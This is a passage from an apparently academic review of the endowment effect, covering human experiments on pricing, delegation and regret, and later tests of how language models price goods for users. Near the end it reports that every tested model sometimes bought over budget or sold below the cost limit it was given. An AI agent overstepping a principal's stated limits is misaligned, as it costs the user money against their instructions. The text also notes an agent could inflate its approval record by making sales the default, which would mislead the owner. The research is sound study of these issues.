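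Weaver and Frederick also varied the value while keeping the reference price fixed. They asked 40 students to price two unusual chocolate bars, each with a $7.50 tag. The students would pay $3.59 for the more popular flavour and $2.75 for the other, but as sellers they asked for about the same amount for both, $5.18 and $5.28. An owner's asking price may therefore depend little on how much she likes what she is selling. They conclude that the buying price is the better measure of value, and report that it was more closely related to other signs of how much people wanted the good.

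Their model also applies to swaps. When packets of highlighter pens and cord straps carried labels with their real prices, about $4 each, 93 percent of people who started with the highlighters ended up with highlighters, as did 56 percent of those who started with the straps. When the labels showed prices of around $1 instead, the figures were 76 and 72 percent.

The evidence that the gap disappears is weaker than the evidence that it shrinks. Sellers of the $1.49 candy still asked for 38 cents more than buyers offered, a difference of almost a third, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this from chance. In a hypothetical version of the lottery with a $250 prize and 368 participants, sellers asked for $44 and buyers offered $22 even at the middle reference price. Weaver and Frederick suggest that some participants had a different reference price in mind, but they did not measure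 what price participants were using.

In *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020) asked people what they thought goods cost. In their first experiment, owners of a university water bottle wanted a median of £4.00 for it, and non-owners offered £1.00. Everyone then estimated water bottle prices at nine points from the cheap end of the market to the expensive end, with prizes for accuracy. The two groups gave similar estimates, so beliefs about what bottles cost do not explain why owners asked for more. The median owner's asking price matched the 34th percentile of the prices that person believed shops charged, and the median non-owner's offer matched the 3rd.

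In a second experiment, both groups gave a median estimate of £5 for the bottle's price. The correlation between sellers' asking prices and their own estimates was 0.76, compared with 0.49 for buyers' offers. Achtypi and colleagues conclude that sellers ask for roughly what they think the item should cost, while buyers hold out for a bargain. However, a student who offers £1 for a £5 bottle may simply not want a bottle. The correlations could also arise because someone who likes the bottle both wants more for it and assumes it costs more.

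When Simmons asked people why they had given a higher selling price than buying price, 82.5 percent agreed with at least one reason about avoiding a bad deal, and only 18.8 percent with one about loss. These answers fit the model, although the questions were hypothetical and people may not know why they chose those prices.

Some results do not fit Weaver and Frederick's theory. It predicts that a buyer who already has a mug will offer v for a second one, like any other buyer, but the owners in the experiment by Morewedge and colleagues offered nearly twice as much. Weaver and Frederick acknowledge that Strahilevitz and Loewenstein's study is also a problem for the theory. In that study, people who had owned a mug for 20 minutes wanted more for it than people who had just received one, and they also offered more to get it back after losing it. Weaver and Frederick accept that their theory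 should supplement loss aversion rather than replace it.

An agent that suspects Maya of avoiding a bad deal should find out which price she has in mind and whether she could get it. If private buyers regularly pay $140 for bicycles like hers, refusing $70 is sensible because she has a better alternative. If $140 is what a shop charges for a cleaned and guaranteed bicycle, and the shop would pay her only $60, she is comparing the offer with a price that no one will pay her. Telling her this may lower her limit without any attempt to persuade her.

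### Misunderstanding the procedure

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded from the smooth trade in tokens that neither confusion nor a habit of haggling caused the gap for mugs. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler doubted this. In a 2005 study, they explained the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure at length, let people practise it by trading lottery tickets for real money, and kept the answers anonymous.

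Ericson and Fuster report that the gap for mugs then disappeared. Across three experiments with 74 people, buyers' prices were slightly higher than sellers', but the difference was small enough to be chance. The gap for mugs did appear under a version of the older procedure, while tokens had no gap under either procedure. Plott and Zeiler therefore argued that people can trade tokens correctly and still misunderstand what to do with a mug.

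In 2007 they turned to swaps, which are harder to misunderstand. They suggested that people might see the object they received as a gift and feel rude giving it back, or assume that the experimenter had picked the better item for them. When they made clear that chance had decided who got what, stopped stressing ownership and let people choose in private, most or all of the reluctance to swap went away.

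Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden questioned the training explanation in 2011. They randomly assigned people to Plott and Zeiler's procedure or to a version of the older one, and paid everyone the same fee for turning up. Neither group showed a significant gap for mugs, so training could not explain its absence. They suspected the fee, because people who have just received money from an experimenter may spend it more freely. They also found a gap for lottery tickets, in their own data and in Plott and Zeiler's practice rounds, and it did not shrink with repetition. Plott and Zeiler replied that irrational choices and mistaken beliefs about the odds had distorted the results for tickets.

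A 2011 experiment by Koh and Wong partly supports Plott and Zeiler. It used a very similar procedure but left out the practice round, and a modest gap reappeared. Training probably reduces the gap, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the gap for lottery tickets persisted after training.

Maya may make this mistake with an agent because people who sell a bicycle themselves usually start high and come down. She may say $90 because she expects the buyer to push her to $70. If the agent treats $90 as her limit and bargains upwards from there, it adds a second margin to the one she has already included, and it may lose the sale. The agent could instead explain that it will try to get more than the figure she gives and will walk away from any offer below it. If she then lowers her price to $70, the other $20 was room for bargaining rather than part of what the bicycle was worth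 to her.

### Which reasons come to mind first

According to query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan applied to the endowment effect in 2007, people often have no price in mind until someone asks for one. They then work one out by asking themselves questions, and the reasons they think of first make later ones harder to recall. Owners first think of reasons to keep the item, while buyers first think of reasons to keep their money.

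Johnson and colleagues found that buyers had more positive thoughts about money than sellers did, and more negative thoughts about the mug. When they told people to think about the reasons in the opposite order, the endowment effect disappeared. Because the experimenters changed the order themselves, this is more than a correlation. But telling an owner to start with reasons for selling may also suggest to her that the experimenter wants her to sell.

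A 2000 study by Ziv Carmon and Dan Ariely shows how hard it can be to distinguish differences in attention from the other explanations. They asked students to price tickets to a college basketball final. When they raised the price printed on the ticket from $15 to $45, buyers' offers rose from about $65 to about $95, but sellers' prices stayed at about $175. Carmon and Ariely took this as evidence that buyers concentrate on the money and sellers on the game. Weaver and Frederick point out that both printed prices were below what buyers would pay, and that their own model predicts the same result in this range. The candy and pencil experiments favour Weaver and Frederick's interpretation, because there the reference price was above most people's values and it was the sellers who reacted to it.

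Query theory may be compatible with loss aversion. Ericson and Fuster suggest that it could describe the thinking that makes losses seem larger than gains, and they leave open whether loss aversion predicts anything further once a researcher knows what people were thinking about. Morewedge and Giblin (2015), in *Explanations of the endowment effect*, go further and suggest that memory biased by the way a choice is framed may best account for the findings as a whole.

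An agent has to ask its questions in some order, and that order can affect the price an owner names. If the agent asks Maya what she likes about her bicycle before asking for a price, she will probably name a higher figure than if it first asks what she would do with the money. Neither order is neutral, and she may not notice the effect.

### What experience in the market changes

In 2003, John List offered swaps to traders at sports card and collectors' pin shows. Inexperienced traders were reluctant to give up what they had, much like students with mugs, but the most experienced traders and dealers were not. He found the same pattern in 2004 with mugs and chocolate bars, so whatever the dealers had learned also applied to goods other than cards.

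People who mind losses less may be more likely to become dealers. In a third study, which Ericson and Fuster describe as cleaner evidence, List recruited 60 people and paid half of them to trade more over six months. Among those paid to trade, the share who accepted a swap rose from 10 percent to more than 50 percent, while in the other half it stayed below 25 percent. This suggests that experience makes people more willing to trade, although the paid participants may have guessed what List hoped to see.

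What people learn from trading is less certain. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about what one wants from uncertainty about trading itself, such as the fear of hidden costs or of offending the other person. In three practice rounds, they made half of their participants trade their item or lose it, and let the other half choose whether to trade. In a separate final decision, those who had been forced to trade showed no reluctance to trade, but those who had been free to choose were still reluctant. Ericson and Fuster suggest that people who are free to choose make only very attractive trades, so they never learn that ordinary ones are safe.

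If Maya's $90 partly reflects a fear of trading, a reliable agent might reduce that fear in a way market information could not, by checking the buyer, handling the payment and arranging the collection. Her own selling experience matters more here than the agent's, because using an AI system that has negotiated thousands of sales does not make her an experienced seller. Most people seldom sell what they own.

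Researchers commonly find no endowment effect for goods that merchants hold for resale. This may be because merchants expect to sell them, as Kőszegi and Rabin suggest, but Weaver and Frederick's model offers another possible reason. In their model, a merchant sells at or above both the wholesale and the retail price, so the sale is never a bad deal. The mere ownership account fits the finding less well because the merchant owns her stock, unless she never comes to feel that it is hers.

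Experience with markets may also contribute to the gap. In 2011, Apicella and colleagues offered swaps of biscuits and lighters to Hadza hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Those in a village that Western tourists often visited were more reluctant to swap than those far from any market. Weaver and Frederick suggest that the remote Hadza had no usual price in mind that could make a swap seem bad, while List's dealers had learned which prices to ignore. If so, an agent should expect the largest gap with someone like Maya, who knows what things cost but rarely sells them.

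Several of these causes could contribute to the same $90. The table shows how each could produce the extra dollars and the evidence on what might remove them.

| Explanation | What the owner's extra dollars consist of | Does information remove them? | Does experience remove them? | Does rewording remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Compensation for the feeling of losing the good | Probably not, unless it leads her to expect a sale | Perhaps, if she comes to expect to trade | Largely, when the question offers a choice between the good and cash |
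| Mere ownership | Extra liking for the good because it is hers | No clear reason why it should | Dealers show no gap, which this account does not readily explain | Probably not, since owners pay the higher price even as buyers |
| Avoiding a bad deal | Reluctance to sell for less than the usual price | Yes, in large part, if the usual price is lower than she thought | Perhaps, if she learns which prices to ignore | Only if the new wording changes the price she has in mind |
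| Misunderstanding | A margin for haggling, or caution about an unfamiliar procedure | Yes, in some experiments, when it explains the procedure | Yes for swaps, after a few forced trades | Yes, if the new wording makes the task clear |
| Order of reasons | Reasons to keep the good that come to mind first | Only if it changes what she thinks of first | Not directly tested | Yes, when it reverses the order |

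## What happens when another person trades for the owner

The explanations of Maya's $90 price all concern an owner who decides for herself whether to sell. If someone else sells the bicycle for her, her fondness for it and her dislike of losing it may affect the price only through her instructions. Economists and psychologists have run experiments with human delegates, the closest tested comparison for an AI agent. They have examined whether a delegate values a good as highly as its owner does, whether a delegate can predict the owner's price, and whether owners accept different trades when someone else makes them.

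### Whether the delegate shares the owner's attachment

Someone who sells Maya's bicycle for her loses nothing when it is sold. If her extra $50 is compensation for a loss, a delegate left to set the price would not be expected to add it. The second experiment in *Bad riddance or good rubbish?* tested this with brokers who acted for either buyers or sellers of a mug. The two groups set similar prices, but brokers who happened to own the same kind of mug set higher prices, whichever side they acted for.

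Shu's draft describes an experiment with a very similar design. The researchers gave half of 78 students a mug of their own. All the students then filled in a choice list for a stranger who would take part later, deciding on each row whether that person should end up with a mug or cash. The average prices were as follows.

| Person setting the price | For a future buyer | For a future seller |
|---|---|---|
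| Owns a mug | $4.77 | $4.44 |
| Does not own a mug | $3.42 | $3.70 |

Owning a mug added about a dollar to the price, while the stranger's role made no clear difference. Students also gave almost the same guesses of how much the stranger would like the mug whether or not they owned one. So the owners' higher prices don't seem to come from expecting the stranger to enjoy the mug more.

In Shu's other experiment, sellers asked an average of $4.26 for their own mugs. The students without a mug set a price of $3.70 for a future seller, so they would have sold at some prices that a typical owner refused. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people. The students also knew nothing about the future seller, so they had little to go on except their own opinion of the mug, and they gained nothing from setting a good price.

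A business role may weaken attachment even in people who trade for themselves. In *Endowment effects within corporate agency relationships*, Arlen, Spitzer and Talley (2002) found no significant endowment effect among people cast as agents of a firm. They suggest that the role led people to see a good mainly as something to exchange. Despite the title, these agents were not selling for anyone else. They imagined working for a firm and then traded mugs for cash with that firm for themselves, as Arlen and Tontrup explain in a later draft, *A Process Account of the Endowment Effect*. The result resembles the finding that merchants show no endowment effect for their stock. It does not show how a delegate treats a principal's attachment to her own things.

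An AI agent doesn't own a bicycle it could become attached to, although a language model may have learned owners' pricing habits from its training text. If the agent behaves like a broker who doesn't own a mug, Maya's attachment to her bicycle will affect the price only if she tells the agent about it or the agent allows for it.

### Whether a delegate can predict the owner's price

People make some allowance for an owner's attachment, but usually too little. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, gave mugs to half of a group of Cornell students. The owners would sell for $5.40 on average, but the students without mugs guessed $4.06. The owners overestimated what buyers would pay, guessing $2.93 when the buyers' average was $1.56.

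Nearly half of these students had already learned about the endowment effect from a course lecture on the original mug experiments. Their guesses were no more accurate than the other students', so knowing that owners ask for more did not help them estimate how much more. In a second experiment, Van Boven and colleagues offered some students $2 for a guess within 50 cents of the true average, but this made no clear difference either.

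Two further experiments measured what the mistake costs. Each student acting as a buyer's agent had $10 of a hypothetical buyer's money and could make one offer to one mug owner. The agent kept the rest of the $10 if the offer met or exceeded the owner's lowest acceptable price, and earned nothing otherwise.

| | First experiment, 26 agents | Second experiment, 21 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' average lowest price | $6.83 | $7.38 |
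| Agents' average offer | $4.92 | $6.19 |
| Share of offers that succeeded | 19% | 25% |
| Agents' average earnings | $0.75 | $0.93 |
| Most profitable single offer | $6.50 | $8.00 |
| Share of owners who would have accepted it | 62% | 75% |
| Average earnings from that offer | $2.15 | $1.50 |

The most profitable offer balances the chance of a sale against the money left over. In the first experiment, an offer of $6.50 would have left the agent $3.50 and succeeded 62 percent of the time, for average earnings of about $2.15. The agents earned about a third of that. In the second experiment, they also earned less than they could have, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

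Low offers alone don't prove that the agents misjudged the owners, because some agents may have been gambling on a large profit. Two findings make gambling a less likely explanation. In the second experiment, 11 of the agents first said what they would ask for the mug if it were theirs. They named $5.45 on average, almost $2 less than real owners asked, and those who named lower prices also made lower offers. Imagining that they owned the mug did not lead them to offer more than the other agents did.

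Owning a mug did help the agents. Van Boven and colleagues gave some agents a mug to keep before they made an offer for someone else's, and their average offer rose from $5.36 to $6.24. Agents who were simply gambling would have had no reason to offer more. Van Boven and colleagues conclude that owning a mug helped the agents understand how owners feel, but the broker experiment suggests that people who own a mug may simply think mugs are worth more. The agents' explicit predictions slightly favour this second explanation, because agents who owned a mug estimated the other person's price to be only 45 cents higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

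Experience improved agents' offers only for the good they had been trading. In a separate experiment that Van Boven and colleagues summarise, agents made offers to five owners in turn and learned each owner's lowest price after making the offer. By the fifth round, their offers nearly matched the owners' prices. When the experimenters introduced a different good, the offers fell back to where they had started. The agents had learned what owners wanted for that first object, but not that owners generally ask for more than a buyer expects.

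The size of the mistake also depends on the good. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 76 students. Owners asked $2.52 for a chocolate bar and $1.66 for a highlighter pen, but buyers guessed that owners would ask almost the same for both, $1.11 for the chocolate and $1.10 for the pen. Buyers missed most of the owners' extra reluctance to part with the chocolate, so a delegate's guesses may be least accurate for the things that people care about most.

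In the mug experiments, guesses about owners' prices were roughly a quarter to a third too low. A similar guess about Maya's $90 minimum would be somewhere in the $60s. A buyer's agent that made this mistake would offer too little and leave without the bicycle, as most of the students left without a mug. Maya's own agent would sell for $70 because that is above its estimate of her minimum. But her agent can ask her for her price, which the students could not do with the owners.

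But an agent also has to believe the answer. When no deal resulted, owners and buyers' agents both rated the other person's greed as a more likely reason than the effect of owning or not owning a mug. A human delegate who thinks that way may treat Maya's $90 as an opening bid and look for a lower "real" figure. Sometimes the delegate would be right, since owners do add a margin for haggling. The experiments suggest, though, that people are too quick to suspect greed when someone else's price surprises them.

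An AI agent with records from many bicycle sales might learn to predict the average owner's price quite well, as the students did after five rounds. It would learn less from those records about this owner's attachment to her bicycle, and they might not help at all if she later wants to sell a violin.

### Whether delegating changes what the owner accepts

Letting someone else handle the sale could also change the owner's limit. Arlen and Tontrup (2015) argue in *Does the Endowment Effect Justify Legal Intervention?* that much of the endowment effect comes from anticipated regret. Maya may be picturing herself selling the bicycle for $70, seeing a similar one go for $120 the next week, and blaming herself. On this account, part of her $90 compensates her for that risk.

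Arlen and Tontrup's explanation is close to avoiding a bad deal, but they argue that people regret only decisions they feel responsible for. If someone else shares the decision, an owner should expect less regret and accept trades she would otherwise refuse. They tested this with agents and with voting, and they report that most people traded under each arrangement.

Their earlier draft describes the agent experiment in detail, though the published figures may differ. At the University of Jena in Germany, each participant drew a lottery ticket marked "heads" or "tails". The ticket paid €8 if it matched a coin toss. Participants could swap it for a ticket marked with the other side of the coin and receive 25 cents for doing so. Both tickets had the same chance of winning, so swapping was worth 25 cents more than keeping the original.

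Regret can explain why someone would turn this down. She loses half the time whether she swaps or keeps her original ticket. Suppose losing after a swap feels worse than losing with the original ticket, and she would pay an amount d to avoid the difference. The extra regret from swapping is then worth d/2 on average, so she accepts the 25 cents only if d is less than 50 cents. Anything that lowers d, such as having someone else to blame, should make her more willing to swap.

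Some participants decided alone whether to swap or keep a ticket. Others had an agent, a real person who had chosen in an earlier session and earned €2 for swapping and nothing for keeping. These participants learned the agent's choice and could veto it without affecting the agent's pay. In another condition, participants could either use such an agent or decide for themselves.

People might also have copied the agent because they thought the agent knew something they didn't. To make this unlikely, the experimenters used a coin toss and checked that participants understood the agent had no extra information. They also told some participants what an agent had chosen for a different person, then left them to decide alone. If the agent's choice had worked as advice, these participants should have followed it too.

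| Who decided | Participants | Share who swapped | Extra regret expected from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner alone | 64 | 30% | 0.82 |
| The owner, after learning what someone else's agent chose | 39 | 28% | 0.67 |
| An agent, unless the owner used a veto | 45 | 69% | 0.27 |
| The owner or an agent, as the owner preferred | 59 | 51% | not measured |

The draft reports that 11 of 39 people in the control condition swapped, which is 28 percent, although it prints this as 39 percent. Either figure is far below the 69 percent for people with their own agent, so advice does not explain the result.

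The last column comes from a questionnaire in which participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much regret they would feel if they swapped and lost, and if they kept their ticket and lost. The difference between the two ratings was much smaller for people with an agent. People who expected more regret from a losing swap were less likely to have swapped. However, participants answered after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their choices.

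### How far regret explains the result

When every participant had an agent, the swap went ahead unless the participant stopped it. People often leave a default in place out of inertia, without thinking about blame. Arlen and Tontrup see this as partly supporting their own account, because people generally feel less responsible for what they allow than for what they do. Still, the comparison between 30 and 69 percent does not distinguish a wish to avoid blame from reluctance to intervene.

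Another possible explanation is that participants who knew the agent earned money only by swapping expected to lose their first ticket, which made it easier to give up. But the threat of a forced exchange hardly changed the Swiss sellers' prices, so this effect was probably small.

The condition with an optional agent is better at ruling out inertia as an explanation, because using the agent required a decision and added ten minutes to a fifteen-minute experiment. Even so, 29 of the 59 participants chose to delegate, and 26 of those 29 let the swap go through. Ninety-seven percent of participants predicted that the agent would swap, so they did not delegate out of curiosity about what it would do. When participants were given €1 to keep or bet on that prediction, they bet 83 cents on average.

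Only four of the 30 people who decided for themselves (13 percent) swapped their tickets, compared with 90 percent of those who delegated. Delegating did not cause all of this difference, because the people who wanted to swap were the ones with a reason to choose an agent. Many of those who delegated would probably have swapped anyway. The fair comparison is between everyone who had the option, of whom 51 percent swapped, and the people who were not offered an agent, of whom 30 percent did. The option seems to have persuaded about one person in five, and roughly half of the people who had it still kept their tickets.

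The participants who changed their behaviour are the best evidence for the regret account. They could have had the same 25 cents sooner by swapping the ticket themselves, so they seem to have wanted the trade but not the responsibility for it. Their reluctance to trade came from having to decide, not from valuing the first ticket more. Tontrup (2023) reports a similar pattern in *Behavioral-Self-Management*. Participants looked up information about other people's choices when it would help them go through with a good trade, and avoided it when it might put them off.

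Information about other people's choices can by itself reduce the sense of responsibility. In another condition in the draft, participants were more likely to swap after learning that most people in an earlier session had swapped. The information was true, but the experimenters had picked the session in which agents made the decisions. An AI agent could influence Maya in the same way by telling her how many owners accepted offers like hers, and it could also choose which owners to mention.

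### From paid human agents to software

The lottery experiment can show only so much about Maya, because its two tickets were equivalent and anyone who swapped was at least as well off in money, whatever her reason for hesitating. Maya's choice is between a bicycle and a buyer's $70, which are not equivalent, and only she can say which she prefers. If delegating leads her to accept the $70, she may have avoided a pointless worry, or she may have given up something worth more to her than the money.

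The experiment also did not measure anyone's lowest price. The 25-cent bonus was about 6 percent of a ticket's average payout of €4. Owners who accept that bonus when an agent arranges the swap will not necessarily take $20 less for a $90 bicycle. Regret may also matter more for lottery tickets than for most possessions, because the coin toss shows at once whether the swap was a mistake, while Maya might never find out what another buyer would have paid.

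*Trading and Attentional Focus* (Tontrup, 2019) reports an experiment that used prices and agents together. Sellers traded in a market where they could profit by asking more than the good was worth to them, as sellers usually can outside the laboratory. The gap between selling and buying prices shrank to a fifth of its usual size, which Tontrup attributes to sellers thinking about what buyers would pay instead of about the good. When agents carried out the trades on the sellers' instructions, the gap disappeared. This arrangement is closer to Maya's, since she would give her agent a limit to follow. But the market alone had removed four fifths of the gap, so delegation accounts for only the remaining fifth.

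How the agents were paid also matters. In the ticket experiment, an agent who wanted the €2 also did what was best for the owner's earnings. An agent paid for each completed sale would have the same reason to sell Maya's bicycle for $55, but that sale would be against her interests. Participants knew how their agents were paid and still let most of the swaps go through. That was sensible because the tickets were equivalent, but it doesn't show that owners would veto a trade when they should.

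All of these delegates were people, and the regret account depends on how owners assign blame. Arlen and Tontrup draw on research showing that people hold the last person to act mainly responsible for the outcome. They also cite a 2012 experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, in which one player could either divide some money or let a second player do it. When the division was unfair, the players who lost out mostly punished the person who made it, even though the first player had obviously handed over the decision to get that result.

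An owner might not blame software in this way. If Maya sets a floor of $70 and a program sells at $70, she made the last real choice, and she may regret it as much as if she had met the buyer herself. If she lets the program choose the price, she has more reason to feel that it made the decision. She might then blame the program, or blame herself for trusting it. The experiments with human agents cannot show which is more likely.

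Researchers could test why owners accept the swap by assigning each participant in the ticket experiment a human agent, an AI agent free to choose, or a fixed rule that swaps every ticket unless the owner objects. If people accepted the swap equally often in all three groups, inertia would be enough to explain the original result. If they accepted it more often from a human agent than from the AI agent, owners would seem to need a person to share the blame.

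The answer would affect how an AI agent should present an offer. It could ask Maya, "Shall I accept $70?", or tell her, "I'll accept $70 this evening unless you object." She can refuse either way, but the second message makes the sale the default and leaves the agent to act, as in the condition where 69 percent of participants let the swap go ahead. An agent that reports only how many of its deals the owner approved would look better with the second message, even if she would have turned some of them down when asked directly.

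## How language models price goods and use the limits they are given

If a buyer offers $55 for Maya's bicycle and she has told her agent nothing about price, the agent's response depends on the prices the model learned to produce in training. If she has stated a minimum, the agent might accept less, or it might keep to the minimum but ask for a lower price than it would have without one.

### Selling prices below buying prices

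Researchers test language models for the endowment effect by describing ownership in a prompt. In one prompt, they tell the model that it has just received a mug and ask for the lowest price it would accept. In another, they tell it that it does not own the mug and ask for the highest price it would pay. Because no mug or money changes hands, the answers show which price the model associates with each role, not how much it values the mug.

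Early tests avoided this direct comparison. GPT-3.5 was reluctant to answer questions about money, so Suri, Slater and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, 2023) tested it for the endowment effect by asking it to imagine owning two identical rare coins and giving one to a museum. GPT-3.5 kept the coin it had owned for longer in 37 of 40 trials, and 34 of 40 people did the same. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024) tested 20 models on 30 biases in management decisions. The endowment effect ranked 27th by average score, and GPT-4o scored only 0.06 for it on a scale from −1 to 1.

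In *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested how four open-weight models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B) price everyday goods such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. Under neutral wording, all four gave selling prices below their buying prices, the reverse of the human pattern. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89, a ratio of 0.66. In the mug experiments with people, the ratio was above 2.

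The explanations of human pricing do not easily account for a selling price below the buying price. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with η at 1, Qwen3-4B's two prices would require a λ of about 0.62, which would mean it weighs gains more heavily than losses. But when Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money, its choices implied a λ close to 1, or roughly equal weights. Weaver and Frederick's model does not allow such a selling price.

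The model may set selling prices below buying prices because it treats selling as getting rid of something unwanted. Tak and colleagues checked this with two more selling prompts. Qwen3-4B's average price was $3.84 when the prompt said that the owner wanted to get rid of the item. It was $4.13, still far below the buying price, when the prompt described the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. They suggest that training a model to be helpful may lead it to name a fair price instead of holding out for a high one. The buying answers may also follow shop prices, while the selling answers follow the lower prices that private sellers usually get. The experiment does not test either of these last two explanations.

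The researchers also tried to change the prices by steering the models towards an emotion, either by describing it in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's buying price exceeded its selling price by $2.72. With disgust, the difference was $1.64 when the emotion was in the prompt and $6.02 when it was added internally. Steering changed the size of the gap but did not reliably restore the human order, in which the selling price is higher, in any of the models. Disgust in the prompt also lowered Qwen3-4B's selling price from $5.17 to $3.18, so an agent's price might shift with the emotional tone of its instructions.

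The models in this test are small, and larger ones may behave differently. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, October 2026) gives some evidence about newer systems. It covers nine models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, their estimated λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with the human average of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found.

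These models have little loss aversion, so if loss aversion is what makes owners ask for more, it should raise the models' selling prices only slightly. However, the study did not measure selling prices, and even in people, choices between gambles are a poor guide to λ in other settings. When the models rated how winning or losing money would feel, one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses. An agent that used such ratings to imagine how Maya would feel about losing her bicycle could underestimate her reluctance to sell.

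### What models accept on a user's behalf

An agent normally prices things for someone else. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, June 2025) tested six models as assistants deciding whether a user should accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting an extra hour for an appointment. The researchers varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which the model would accept half the time. That amount is similar to a willingness to accept, except that the model sets it and the user bears the inconvenience.

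| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Electric shock at half of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

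Claude 3.5 Sonnet required €11 for an hour of waiting, about 55 times the €0.20 that Gemini 2.0 Flash required. A user who had not said how much she valued her time would have sold an hour of it at one of these prices, depending on the model. The study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show which price is closer to what a typical person would want.

The prices also varied with the prompt's wording and language. When the user described the situation in the first person, GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek V3's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. When the researchers translated the prompt into Chinese, Llama 3.3 70B's price rose from €0.96 to more than €1,000. Most of the models also sometimes turned down money that involved no inconvenience and, when asked why, often replied that the offer looked suspicious.

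In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied purchases instead. In February 2026, they had three models choose between two hotel rooms for a traveller, using 240 different pairs. The rooms differed in price and in six features. The researchers estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar affected the choices, then divided each feature's effect by the effect of a dollar to get the implied willingness to pay for it. For example, if a harbour view increases a room's chance of being chosen as much as a HK$264 discount does, the implied willingness to pay for the view is HK$264. They compared the results with a 2015 study of human travellers in Hong Kong.

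| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Each floor higher | HK$8 | HK$11 | HK$11 | HK$22 |
| Hotel club | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Wine and beer in the free mini bar | HK$325 | HK$304 | HK$165 | HK$226 |
| Guest smartphone | HK$1,287 | HK$377 | HK$128 | HK$164 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |

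The human averages show where the models' defaults were unusual, though they are not the right values for any particular traveller. All three models valued the club and free cancellation much more than people did, and the view less. The club's high value came partly from its longer description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed those details, Llama 3.3 70B's valuation of the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A hotel could therefore influence a traveller's agent by writing more about the features it wants to sell.

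A little information about the traveller greatly changed the club's implied value. Three past choices of the more expensive room multiplied it by 6 to 10. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's implied price for the club reached HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. A figure that high means that price barely affected its choices. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, the same model picked the cheaper room every time. Human business travellers valued the club only about 25 percent more than leisure travellers did.

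### Why an agent's own defaults may be too low for an owner

These results suggest that a seller's agent may price an owner's goods too low if it uses its own defaults to fill gaps in its instructions. Suppose an agent has correctly learned that Maya would pay $40 for a bicycle like hers and must now estimate her lowest selling price. If it applied Qwen3-4B's ratio of selling to buying prices, it would estimate about $26, although her actual minimum is $90.

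This is an inference from pricing tests, not negotiations. Tak and colleagues told the model that it owned the goods, and a model might answer differently if it were selling for someone else. Human brokers who did not own a mug also set lower prices than owners asked, so the problem is not unique to software. An agent with good market information might open at $140 and sell for $110 without needing to estimate Maya's minimum. Its default would matter most when the only buyer offers $55 and the agent has to decide whether that is enough.

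### Whether agents keep to a stated limit

Stating the minimum removes the need for a default only if the agent obeys it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having nine models bargain against each other and against themselves. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. They negotiated the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses.

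Both agents knew the retail price. The seller also knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and was told not to sell below it. The buyer had one of five budgets, which it was told not to exceed. For a product with a retail price of $500 and a wholesale cost of $400, the budgets would be $600, $500, $450, $400 and $320. With a budget of $320, no price satisfies both limits, so the agents should walk away.

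Every model sometimes broke its limit. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rates, buying over budget in 11.8 percent of cases and selling below cost in 7.9 percent. GPT-3.5 followed with 6.3 and 5.8 percent. The other seven exceeded their budgets in 0.4 to 4.8 percent of cases. None did so when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the overall rates understate the risk for a buyer whose budget is below it.

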